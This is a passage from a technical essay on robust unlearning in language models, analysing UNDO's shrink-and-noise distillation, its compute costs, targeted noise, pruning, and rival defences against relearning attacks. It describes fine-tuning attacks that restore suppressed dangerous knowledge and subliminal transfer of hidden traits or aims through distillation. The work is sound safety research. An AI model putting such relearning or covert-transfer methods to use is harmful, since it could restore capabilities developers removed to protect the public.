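    change the student's weights to reduce KL(teacher || student)
until the student reaches 95% of the teacher's retain performance
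      or the text runs out
```

The text in the last step still includes the unwanted material. This may matter more here than with a random student, because shrinking and noising the copy could weaken the suppression along with everything else. The student would then have to learn again, from the teacher's near-uniform probabilities, not to predict Korean.

UNDO shrinks one-dimensional arrays without adding noise to them. Lee and colleagues' published pseudocode calls these arrays bias vectors, but Gemma 2 has no biases. Its one-dimensional arrays belong to normalisation layers, which bring the activations to a standard size and then multiply each one by a learned factor. In the usual Gemma code, that factor is $1 + w$, where $w$ is the stored number, so shrinking $w$ moves the factor back towards 1, its value before training. Llama models store the factor itself, so the same code would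 multiply it by 0.4 at $\alpha = 0.6$ and set it to zero at $\alpha = 1$, which would stop any signal from getting through. For Llama models, it would probably be better to move these factors towards 1.

Lee and colleagues credit the shrinking to *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* by Ash and Adams (2020), which studied a different problem, how to keep training a network as new data arrives. Ash and Adams found that a network started from its old weights often did worse on unseen examples than one trained from scratch on all the data. Shrinking the old weights and adding a little noise, now called "shrink and perturb", removed most of this difference.

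### What happens to one weight

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, shrinking reduces a weight of 0.05 to $0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.02$. If the weight is in a 320 by 1,280 matrix, a shape that occurs throughout the language model, the Xavier standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/1600} \approx 0.035$. Multiplying that by $\alpha\beta = 0.06$ gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.002.

The new weight therefore lies between 0.016 and 0.024. Shrinking moved it by 0.03, about 14 times the typical size of the noise. The noise is even smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002, in the matrix that stores a vector for each of the vocabulary's roughly 256,000 tokens. This matrix contains most of the language model's weights, so at these settings UNDO changes the weights mostly by shrinking them.

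Shrinking all of a language model's weights by the same factor has effects that normalisation layers can't fully undo, even though they keep restoring the activations to a standard size. The model computes its attention scores, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, by multiplying two sets of activations, each produced by its own weight matrix. If the weights in both matrices shrink to 40% of their original values, the scores fall to 16% of theirs, and the model spreads its attention much more evenly over the text.

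### Why shrinking alone might work

Lee and colleagues also ran UNDO with $\beta = 0$, which shrinks the weights without adding noise, on the pretrained model Gemma-2-2B. This slowed relearning there too, so noise isn't necessary for the effect. They didn't test shrinkage with noise on the same model, so adding noise might still help.

They say only that the key idea is to damage the whole network to a chosen degree, and that $\beta$ makes the formula more flexible. This doesn't explain why shrinking should help to remove anything. Shrinking alone destroys almost no information, because anyone who knows $\alpha$ can recover the suppressed model by dividing every weight by $1 - \alpha$. Any removal must therefore happen during the distillation that follows.

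The earlier two-weight model, whose output is $w_1 w_2 x$, suggests how this works. Unlearning set $w_1$ to 0 but left $w_2$ at 10, and shrinking now reduces $w_2$ to $10(1-\alpha)$. The student and teacher both output 0 for every input, so distillation leaves $w_2$ at this smaller value. The table shows the effect of the earlier one-step attack on this student.

| $\alpha$ | $w_2$ | $w_1$ after one step | Output for $x = 1$ |
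| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The attack recovers less of the capability because distillation never rebuilt the structure behind it.

In a real network, many of the same weights support both Korean and English, so repairing the English may repair some of the Korean. In the worst case, the student would recover its English by scaling all its weights back up, which would also restore the Korean intact. Something close to this may happen when $\alpha$ is small. With a larger $\alpha$, the student trains for longer and has more opportunity to settle on different weights.

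Small weights are also easier to overwrite. AdamW, the training algorithm Lee and colleagues used, changes a weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate and very little on the weight's size. The same number of steps can therefore change a weight of 0.02 by most of its value and a weight of 0.05 by less than half.

This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test. If it is right, the repaired student's weights should point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's when $\alpha$ is small, and further from that direction as $\alpha$ grows.

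Noise becomes essential when $\alpha$ is close to 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, every weight would be zero and the network couldn't learn. In the two-weight model, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both would stay at zero.

### How much damage is enough

Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and a MaxEnt teacher in both the language and arithmetic settings. Each run ended when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained capabilities or after one pass through the pretraining text, whichever came first. They then ran the 500-step relearning attack on every student and calculated its robustness score, which is 0 for the suppressed model and 1 for a model trained on filtered data.

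More damage made the students more robust but took longer to repair. In the language setting, the robustness score rose roughly linearly with the amount of training. Even $\alpha = 0.2$ noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the student needed about 35% of the pretraining corpus to recover its English.

In the arithmetic setting, relearning became meaningfully slower only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. But the score initially rose more steeply with compute than it did in the language setting, apparently because arithmetic was quicker to repair. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the student needed only about 20% of the corpus. Multiplication may survive light damage better than Korean because it has more in common with the skill being repaired, so a student that rebuilds its addition probably rebuilds some of its multiplication too.

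At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute, according to the abstract of Lee and colleagues' paper. The abstract of the final version, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, has the same figure.

The 95% rule allows the student to end up worse than its teacher, which was already worse than the reference model. The arithmetic teacher solved 79.5% of addition and subtraction problems, so its student could stop training at about 75.5%, compared with 87.5% for the reference model. The language teacher had an English loss of 4.99. If the 5% margin applies to the loss, its student could stop at 5.24, where the typical probability it gives the correct English token could be 22% lower than the teacher's. A company selling a model would probably want to train for longer, and the last few per cent of performance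 usually take the most training.

Lee and colleagues ran a second sweep in the language setting to separate the effects of shrinking and noise. They combined four values of $\alpha$ (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) with four values of $\beta$ (0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1). The table shows how some of these combinations change a weight of 0.05 in the 320 by 1,280 matrix.

| $\alpha$ | Weight after shrinking | Noise at $\beta = 0.05$ | Noise at $\beta = 0.1$ | Noise at $\beta = 1$ |
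| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0.035 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.0009 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0.015 | 0.0012 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ affected robustness and the number of distillation steps much more than the noise scale $\beta$ did. Full-strength noise ($\beta = 1$) helped at $\alpha = 0.1$, where shrinking alone does little damage. At most other values of $\alpha$, smaller noise scales worked about as well or better.

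This is surprising for the bottom right corner of the table, where the noise is larger than the shrunken weight. One would expect that much noise to disrupt the Korean far more than $\beta = 0.05$ does. Perhaps shrinking the weights to 30% and then running a long repair already disrupts it so much that the noise adds little. The sweep covers only one small model and one capability, so $\beta$ may matter more elsewhere.

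The right $\alpha$ will probably vary too. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee expects the necessary damage to depend on the model's size, how long it trained and the capability being removed. A developer can't simply copy $\alpha = 0.6$ from a model with 100 million weights, and may have to try several values, running a separate distillation and separate relearning attacks for each.

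### One round of damage or several

A reader commenting on Lee and colleagues' post about the paper asked whether several rounds of light damage, each followed by distillation, would work better than one round of heavy damage. Two rounds at $\alpha = 0.37$ would leave the same 40% of a weight as one round at $\alpha = 0.6$, if distillation between the rounds didn't make the weight grow again.

One of the authors replied that the team had tried different schedules and found that, for the same total noise and robustness, damaging the copy once made distillation faster than damaging it repeatedly. They hadn't tested this thoroughly, but the result makes sense, because each new round of damage undoes some of the previous round's repair.

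The language runs already used weight decay, which shrinks every weight by multiplying it by slightly less than 1 at each training step. At Lee and colleagues' settings, a weight that training didn't otherwise change would shrink by about 8% every thousand steps. This helps the method slightly, because weights used only for Korean would keep shrinking while training restores the student's English. The arithmetic runs had no weight decay.

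### How the compute was counted

Lee and colleagues calculated the 60–80% figure by dividing the number of training steps UNDO took by the number that training on filtered data took. This ratio is a fair measure of compute only if every step involves the same amount of work, which isn't the case here.

Because of the teacher's forward pass, distillation takes about $8N$ operations per token instead of $6N$. The steps may also process different amounts of text. If $b$ is the number of tokens per step, then

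$$\text{ratio of operations} = \text{ratio of steps} \times \frac{b_{\text{UNDO}}}{b_{\text{filtered}}} \times \frac{8}{6}.$$

In the arithmetic setting, both kinds of training used 360 passages per step (24 small batches of 15), so only the teacher's forward pass makes their operations per step differ. In the language setting, the published settings list 400 passages per step for pretraining (80 batches of 5) but only 240 for distillation (60 batches of 4), which partly offsets the teacher's forward pass. The table converts the ratio of steps into a ratio of operations.

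| Ratio of steps | Operations, arithmetic | Operations, language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 27% | 16% |
| 35% | 47% | 28% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% |
| 80% | 107% | 64% |

If arithmetic needs the upper end of the 60–80% range, matching the filtered model takes slightly more computation than training it did. At the lower end, it takes only a fifth less.

The language column is less reliable because the paper describes these runs inconsistently. It says that full distillation took as many steps as pretraining and made one pass through the same text. But with 240 passages per step instead of 400, one pass would take two-thirds more steps, so the listed batch size or one of these statements must be wrong.

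It is also unclear what the 35% for language is a percentage of. The paper calls it a share of the pretraining corpus, but the reference model trained on 2 billion tokens and the oracle on 1 billion. The table shows how much the choice between these two totals matters at $\alpha = 0.6$.

| Meaning of "35%" | Tokens the student reads | Operations compared with training the oracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
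| Share of the oracle's steps, with 240 passages per step | 210 million | 28% |
| Share of the oracle's steps, with 400 passages per step | 350 million | 47% |
| Share of the reference model's corpus | 700 million | 93% |

If the last reading is right, repairing even moderate damage takes almost as much compute as training a new English model from scratch. The published code should show which reading is right, so it is worth checking before quoting a compute saving for the language setting.

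The early stop is another reason for caution, because UNDO's students could stop at 95% of the teacher's performance, whereas the filtered model trained for its full number of steps. A filtered model or a randomly initialised student would also have reached 95% of its final performance before the end of training, so some of UNDO's advantage over full distillation may come from stopping early and not from the inherited weights. Measuring the value of those weights would require training a randomly initialised student under the same stopping rule. Lee and colleagues' main sweep ends at $\alpha = 0.8$, so it doesn't include this comparison.

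However, the count leaves out the compute needed for filtering. A classifier with a tenth as many weights as the model would add only about 3% to pretraining compute if it read the whole corpus once. Much more would be needed if the filter turned out to be faulty, because the developer would have to pretrain again, whereas they can correct a faulty teacher before distilling it.

### Is it cheap enough?

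In a comment on Lee and colleagues' post, Fabien Roger found the results underwhelming. A robustness score of 0.5 takes about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, which he called "brutally expensive". He wrote that one might have hoped to get nearly the full robustness of filtering for 1% of the pretraining compute. He would have predicted much stronger results, and guessed that better-targeted noise could achieve them.

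One author replied that the score makes the method look weaker than it is, because the attack is strong enough to bring even the arithmetic oracle to 50% accuracy. The author granted that 30% of the compute is a lot for half the robustness, but pointed out that developers previously had no option between low-compute suppression and full retraining.

Roger agreed that the score undersells UNDO. He was willing to bet that UNDO would make models harder to jailbreak at 1% of pretraining compute, but he didn't think the team had run experiments to show its value with that much compute. He was right about the language and arithmetic results he was discussing. The experiment on Gemma-2-2B did use far less than 1%, since the student trained on only 0.015% as many tokens as Google had used for pretraining. But there was no filtered version of Gemma to compare it with, so the experiment doesn't show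 how close such a small run comes to the robustness of filtering.

The published figures support Roger on the main point. A score of 0.5 for 30% of the steps and a score of 1 for 60–80% lie close to a straight line, so half the compute gives about half the robustness, and no low-compute setting gives most of it. For a company that publishes its weights, half the robustness may be much less than half as useful, because one attacker who trains for longer can share the result with everyone else. Arithmetic gives more robustness for the compute early on, but the first real gains there need $\alpha = 0.55$.

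The percentages may not carry over to large models. In another comment, the team advised using them to compare noise levels and not as fixed compute requirements, because AI companies may have faster ways to distil. They also suggested starting the student as a noised copy of an existing smaller model instead of a copy of the teacher. That could take less compute, but either the small model would have to go through suppression too, or the damage alone would have to remove the capability.

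UNDO would also look better if full distillation needed less compute than it did in these experiments. If a randomly initialized student needed only 10% of pretraining compute, as one reader had expected, and UNDO's compute fell in the same proportion, half the robustness would take about 3% of pretraining compute. Roger's ratio would still hold, though, and developers could usually choose full distillation, the better option, because it would need little compute too.

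Roger also thought that when UNDO costs half as much as retraining, it isn't much cheaper than distilling into a fresh student, is less robust, and adds risk to what might already be a very expensive operation. He doubted that anyone would want to use it at that cost. An author replied that many companies filter their data, which works but is expensive to repeat when something needs changing.

After this, Roger partly changed his mind. He had overlooked that a light run, using about 10% of retraining compute, could serve as a trial before full distillation, and he said this made UNDO much more relevant.

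A light run could help catch some problems early, such as a badly chosen text mixture or a teacher whose retained skills are hard to copy. It would be less useful for predicting how robust the final student will be. If the trial student relearned virology quickly, the teacher might still be leaking virology through its probabilities, which would also spoil the full run. Or the student's original weights might have kept some virology knowledge through the light damage, which a fresh student wouldn't inherit. To tell which, the developer could distill the same teacher into a small student with random weights. If that student also relearned much faster than a similar one trained on filtered data, the teacher would be the likely cause.

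## Damaging the copy more selectively

UNDO damages every weight to the same degree, so it ruins much of the student's English along with its Korean, and repairing the English takes most of the compute. If the damage fell mainly on weights used only for Korean, the student might lose just as much Korean and need far less repair. For this reason, Roger guessed that better-targeted noise could reduce the compute to 1% of pretraining. Lee and colleagues suggest targeted damage, pruning, and matching internal activations as future work but report no results for any of them, so the available evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

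### Noise aimed at chosen weights

A targeted version of UNDO would give each weight its own mixing coefficient:

$$\theta'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,\theta_i + \alpha_i\beta N_i.$$

The developer would set $\alpha_i$ near 1 for weights that matter only to the forget capability and near 0 for the rest, but the two groups are hard to tell apart.

One option is to use gradients. The gradient of the forget loss with respect to a weight measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the forget capability. Anjarlekar and Pombra (2025), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, divide its size by the size of the same weight's gradient on retain data:

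$$\text{score}_i = \frac{|G_{\text{forget},i}|}{|G_{\text{retain},i}| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score from exploding when the retain gradient is close to zero. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.001. A weight with a forget gradient of 0.02 and a retain gradient of 0.001 scores 10. A weight with 0.05 for both scores about 1, because damaging it would hurt the retained skills just as much.

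The method, GRIN, adds noise to the highest-scoring weights and then trains only those weights with an ordinary unlearning method. Unlike UNDO, it adds the noise before suppression and does not use distillation. The table shows the percentage of questions that a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly after unlearning with NPO.

| Weights trained | WMDP cybersecurity, no noise | WMDP cybersecurity, noise | General knowledge, no noise | General knowledge, noise |
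| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0 | | 58.5 | |
| Random choice | 34.0 | | 58.0 | |
| All | 28.2 | 27.5 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| Highest scores | 28.0 | 26.0 | 57.0 | 57.7 |

Choosing weights by score clearly worked better than choosing them at random, but the noise made only a small difference. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, adding noise to the chosen weights had almost no effect. The "targeted" noise may also have covered much of the model, since Anjarlekar and Pombra tried selecting between 20% and 80% of the weights on that benchmark. Their main results don't include a relearning attack, so they are evidence about suppression but don't test Roger's guess.

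### Neurons that hide knowledge

Another option is to score neurons by attribution. If $h_i$ is a neuron's activation and $P$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the neuron's score is

$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i}.$$

A positive score means that the neuron pushes the model towards the answer, and a negative score means that it pushes the model away.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, used these scores to examine what unlearning does inside a model. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive scores, but in most cases the negative scores grew in magnitude by more than the positive ones shrank. Unlearning had made more neurons suppress the answer, while many of the neurons that supply it still did so. Yang and colleagues call the newly suppressing neurons "spurious unlearning neurons".

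Further training can easily upset this balance. Yang and colleagues used either gradient ascent or GradDiff to make a Llama model with 3 billion weights forget facts about celebrities, until it answered no questions about them correctly. Fine-tuning it on a tenth of the forgotten facts then raised its accuracy on the others to 68% after gradient ascent and 48% after GradDiff.

This is a trap for targeted noise, because UNDO damages a copy of the suppressed model. If the developer looks for influential neurons in that copy, some of them will be inhibitors, and destroying those would release the knowledge. There is a second problem. Since

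$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i} = P\,\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial h_i},$$

a teacher that gives the correct answer almost no probability will tend to have attribution scores near zero everywhere, including in the neurons that still carry the answer. It would probably be safer to calculate the scores on the reference model, before suppression, and then damage the same positions in the copy.

Yang and colleagues also added a penalty to GradDiff that stops the negative scores from growing. In the same attack, the Llama model then recovered 15% instead of 48%. The penalty helped less on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, when the attacker had 30% of the forgotten facts (29% instead of 43%). The scores evidently carry useful information, but they may not identify all the weights behind a fact.

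A direct test needs a model in which the location of the facts is already known. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built one by training personal details of invented people into randomly chosen weights and blocking those training examples from changing any others. They then ran several unlearning methods and checked which weights changed. They measured the probability that a weight from the chosen set gets a higher score for change than a weight from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

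SimNPO, a variant of NPO, suppressed email addresses very well but scored only 0.515. Two methods designed to locate knowledge before editing it, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, did no better. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted GradDiff to the weights known to hold the forget facts, it scored 0.915. This restricted version also leaked the fewest email addresses after further fine-tuning, although SimNPO was equally resistant to leaking numerical details such as phone numbers.

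This supports the idea of targeted noise, but not the current methods for choosing where to add it. The planted facts were also unusually easy to isolate, because the experimenters had confined them to a small share of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be so localised.

A reader who suggested targeted noise to Lee and colleagues argued that the targeting only has to be better than random. That is a fair argument for saving compute but a weaker one for robustness. Unlike uniform noise, which reaches every weight that serves the capability, targeted noise leaves any weights it misses intact.

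### How broad and how spread out

Bruce W. Lee replied to the same reader that success would depend on the capability's breadth, meaning how much it covers in terms a person would recognise, and its spread, meaning how widely it is distributed across the model's weights. He expects robust unlearning to get easier as either one falls, and to become effectively impossible beyond some threshold. Breadth is a rough guide to spread, but he treats them as separate conditions.

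Lee thinks interpretability research has produced good evidence that models often store individual facts, such as the location of a data centre, in specific places. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from the later components that turn it into an answer. It proposes editing the lookup layers, because editing only the later components would leave the fact in the activations, and an attacker might find another way to read it out.

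Deception is at the other extreme. According to Lee, a model that deceives may have to work out what is true, what else would be plausible, what other people believe, and which words would change those beliefs. A good teacher needs most of these skills too, since correcting a student's mistake requires knowing the truth and what the student believes instead. Noise that destroyed the parts used for deception could therefore destroy many useful abilities, which distillation would have to rebuild.

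A broad capability is not always more spread out in the model than a narrow one. Korean is very broad, but its script has its own tokens, each with its own vector in the model's vocabulary matrix, so that part of Korean would be easy to find. Multiplication up to 20 is much narrower but probably harder to separate from addition. Dangerous virology looks difficult in both respects, because it is a large subject that shares most of its concepts with ordinary biology.

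### Pruning and new layers

Pruning removes weights or whole units from a network. Unlike shrinking, it destroys information permanently.

Compression research shows that a pruned model can recover quickly. Nvidia's Minitron researchers cut a model with 15 billion weights down to 8 billion and to 4 billion, then retrained the smaller models by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. This was up to 40 times fewer tokens than training such models from scratch would take, and a little over 1% of the 8 trillion used to train the original model.

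That is close to the saving Roger hoped for, but the Minitron researchers wanted to keep every ability, so they removed the units that mattered least. Nobody seems to have measured whether pruning followed by distillation from a suppressed teacher slows relearning. One could adapt the technique by judging each unit's importance on retain text alone. Units that serve only Korean would then be rated unimportant and removed first, while units shared with English would stay.

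Pruning with little repair can badly damage knowledge the model should keep. In Anjarlekar and Pombra's comparison on TOFU, a pruning method reduced the model's accuracy on key facts about the authors it was meant to forget from 95% to 9%, but accuracy on the authors it was meant to remember also fell, from 96% to 29%. They fine-tuned the model only briefly after pruning, so billions of tokens of distillation might well have repaired more.

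A cruder option, which also seems untested as a starting point for UNDO, is to replace a few whole layers with random weights. The developer needs to know only roughly where the capability is, but replacing the wrong layers could be useless. In Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birthdays, the first half of the layers learned the dates and the second half learned to suppress them. Reinitialising the second half would have removed the suppression but left the dates intact, and distillation would then have trained the suppression back in.

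### Matching activations as well as outputs

Lee and colleagues also suggest training the student to match the teacher's internal activations. This gives the student many more numbers to learn from at each token, so it could speed up the repair. They have not reported testing this, and there is a reason to expect problems.

In the two-weight model, shrinking helped because distillation on outputs left $w_2$ at its smaller value, which is 4 at $\alpha = 0.6$. But if the input passes through $w_2$ first, the teacher's internal activation is $10x$ and the student's is $4x$. Training the student to match the teacher's activation would push $w_2$ back to 10, and the one-step attack would again restore the capability completely.

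Distillation on outputs works because the capability hidden in the teacher never reaches the student, but matching activations could transfer it. A developer might reduce this risk by matching activations only on retain text, though shared structure could still transfer some of the capability. RMU doesn't clearly solve this problem either, because it scrambles the activations at one layer on forget text, but the layers before the ones it changes still compute what they did in the reference model.

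### Subliminal learning

Every method that starts from a copy carries a further risk because the student and teacher share weights. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a teacher that preferred owls generated number sequences. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a student on the rest, and the student came to prefer owls too. The trait did not transfer in their tests when the teacher and student came from different base models.

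They also showed the effect in a small image classifier, and Chauhan and Shah (2026) reproduced it in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that mean nothing. It learns to recognise handwritten digits, with no training on the extra outputs. A student with the same initial weights then learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise. The student recognised 54% of real digits, against 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on a digit or a label.

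The theoretical argument is short. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher then moves a small distance $\Delta$. On any input, its outputs change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is again the matrix of output derivatives. If the student takes one small step to imitate those outputs, with squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, it moves by

$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

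The student moves partly towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, whatever the input. If the teacher's step strengthened a love of owls, imitating the teacher's numbers will tend to strengthen it in the student too. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this condition is only binary, so it doesn't give the size of the effect.

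The same algebra applies to a lightly damaged copy, with $\Delta$ now the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. When UNDO only shrinks the weights, $\Delta = \alpha\theta$, so distillation initially tends to scale them back up. This effect depends on how the weights change the output, so it would mainly affect weights that are also used for English. With heavy damage, the approximation fails and the argument is of very little use for prediction.

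Chauhan and Shah came closest to testing noised copies. They added increasing amounts of noise to the shared initial weights before training the teacher, and the student's accuracy on digits fell smoothly towards chance. This accuracy closely tracked how similar the two networks' internal activations were. But they added noise to an untrained network, whereas UNDO damages a trained one, mostly by shrinking its weights. In their classifier, which has no bias terms, shrinking every weight by the same factor would only rescale the activations, and their similarity measure ignores scale, so it would show no damage. Attention makes language models more complicated, but this is a reason to doubt that shrinking alone closes the channel.

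A fresh student may not be completely safe either. In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* still treated shared initial weights as a requirement, as Lee had in his essay. In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer without them in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They taught small language models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, to favour an animal, then trained students on number sequences the teachers generated. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability in those runs, in percentage points.

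| What teacher and student share | Pythia, share of runs | Pythia, median rise | OLMo, share of runs | OLMo, median rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For Pythia, sharing the data means seeing the same documents in the same order, and for OLMo it means using the same corpus. Sharing a whole pretrained model made transfer much stronger in both families. An UNDO student is closest to this case, because it inherits the teacher's finished weights. All the students in the table had been pretrained, so it doesn't cover a randomly initialised student.

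Tang and colleagues also distilled from the teacher's probabilities, as UNDO does, and found that traits passed more consistently and with less training. Ordinary leakage, which could also reach a fresh student, explains part of this. The biased teacher ranked words related to its animal among its ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it when student and teacher came from the same model.

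No published experiment seems to have tested subliminal learning in noised copies, and Chauhan and Shah note that work on distillation-based unlearning has not addressed the risk. Lee and colleagues' relearning attacks already capture any such effect on the capability being removed, since they test the finished student. It is still unclear what else the copy inherits, such as a bias or a hidden aim that nobody thought to test for. An experimenter could give a reference model a harmless preference for owls, suppress it, and then use text without animals to distil the model into copies with different values of $\alpha$ and into a fresh student. Fine-tuning each student on a few examples of the preference would show how much damage a copy needs before it relearns the preference no more readily than the fresh student does.

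## How other ways of resisting relearning compare

At $\alpha = 0.6$, UNDO's student needed roughly 20% of the pretraining corpus to recover its arithmetic and 35% to recover its English. Several other methods use only a few hundred fine-tuning steps to try to make a model resist relearning. If that resistance held up against a strong attack, there would be little reason to use distillation.

### Flatter losses and noisier activations

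Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which the capability stays suppressed even after someone moves them slightly. Let $\ell_f$ be an unlearning loss that is low when the model suppresses the capability, and $\ell_r$ the loss on retain data. SAM solves

$$\min_\theta \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta) \Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the largest change it guards against and $\lambda$ is the weight of the retain loss. At each step, the algorithm moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises $\ell_f$ fastest, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This takes two gradient calculations on the forget text instead of one.

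In the two-weight model, whose output is $w_1 w_2 x$, unlearning leaves $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 10$. Within a radius of $\rho = 0.01$ around these weights, the largest output for $x = 1$ is about 0.1. SAM can reduce this output only by shrinking $w_2$, which slows relearning. But the one-step attack moved $w_1$ by 0.1, ten times the radius, and SAM provides no guarantee at that distance.

Representation noising (RepNoise) works on internal activations instead. Its loss has roughly the form

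$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{retain}} + a\,L_{\text{noise}} - b\,L_{\text{forget}},$$

where $L_{\text{noise}}$ pushes the activations on forget text towards random noise and the last term raises the prediction loss on that text. The hope is that fine-tuning will find no useful signal in the activations to build on.

The evidence on SAM conflicts. Fan and colleagues added it to NPO on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and found that it improved resistance to relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and jailbreaks. Xiao and colleagues made the same addition on Llama 3.1 and found no benefit on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. After their attack, the model scored 57.1% with NPO alone and 57.7% with SAM added, compared with 57.6% before unlearning. On biology, SAM lowered the score after the attack from 66.7% to 61.9%, but the attack still restored most of the accuracy that unlearning had removed.

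The difference may come from the attacks. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 steps at a single learning rate, while Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 passes through their attack data and took the highest smoothed accuracy reached along the way. A method that guards against small changes to the weights would be expected to fail against a longer attack. This explanation isn't certain, because the two experiments also used different versions of Llama and different forget data.

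Latent adversarial training trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations. Even in the gentler test, it gave no consistent improvement over plain RMU. TAR improved resistance, but it made the model considerably worse at written tasks such as following instructions and solving mathematics problems.

### Unlearning in the minor directions

The new combination of MCU and CIR did well in Xiao and colleagues' tests on held-out facts. Both are based on the idea that ordinary unlearning changes the parts of a model's activations that relearning restores most easily.

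A model's activations on some text are points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these points vary most, then the direction of most variation at right angles to it, and so on. In Llama 3.1, the first few directions account for most of the variation. Xiao and colleagues call these the dominant components and the rest the minor components.

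They measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component, and how much of that movement a relearning attack reversed. Most of the movement was along dominant components, and the attack often reversed more than 90% of it. Movement along minor components was smaller, but the attack reversed a smaller share of it. This held for every unlearning loss they tried.

Their theory gives a formula for the share of the change along direction $k$ that an attack of $T$ steps reverses:

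$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one.

| Attack steps | Dominant component recovered | Minor component recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 86% | 2% |
| 500 | 100% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% |

On this formula alone, an attacker who trained a hundred times longer would recover everything. Xiao and colleagues therefore also argue that the attack data affects dominant and minor components differently. Dominant components carry features that many texts share, so every example pushes them in the same direction. The details in minor components are specific to one example, so pushes from different examples tend to cancel, however long the attack lasts.

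Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant part of each activation $h$ before calculating the unlearning loss:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k \rangle\, v_k.$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation and $v_1, \dots, v_{K-1}$ are the top principal components. The loss can then fall only if the remaining, minor part changes.

MCU needs an existing unlearning loss to modify. It worked best with MLP Breaking, which trains the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers (the parts thought to store much of its factual knowledge) to stop pointing in their original direction. Suppose an output is 10 along a dominant direction and 1 along a minor one. The gradient of the ordinary loss moves the dominant part ten times as fast as the minor part. MCU removes the dominant part from the loss, so the gradient moves only the minor part.

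Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang published in 2025, filters the weight updates instead of the loss. For one example, the ordinary update to a weight matrix is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^{\top},$$

where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output and $\eta$ is the learning rate. CIR takes the common directions out of both $a$ and $g$ before multiplying them.

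This also protects the model's other abilities. Suppose the activation on a sentence about a virus is $a = (10, 1)$, where the first number reflects something common to nearly all text and the second is specific to the virus. On an unrelated sentence with activation $(10, 0)$, the unfiltered update changes the matrix's output in proportion to $10 \times 10 + 1 \times 0 = 100$. CIR reduces $a$ to $(0, 1)$, which reduces the effect on the unrelated sentence to zero.

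The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on held-out questions after the attacker has fine-tuned it on the other four-fifths of the facts. Guessing would give 25%.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years of events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no unlearning or attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
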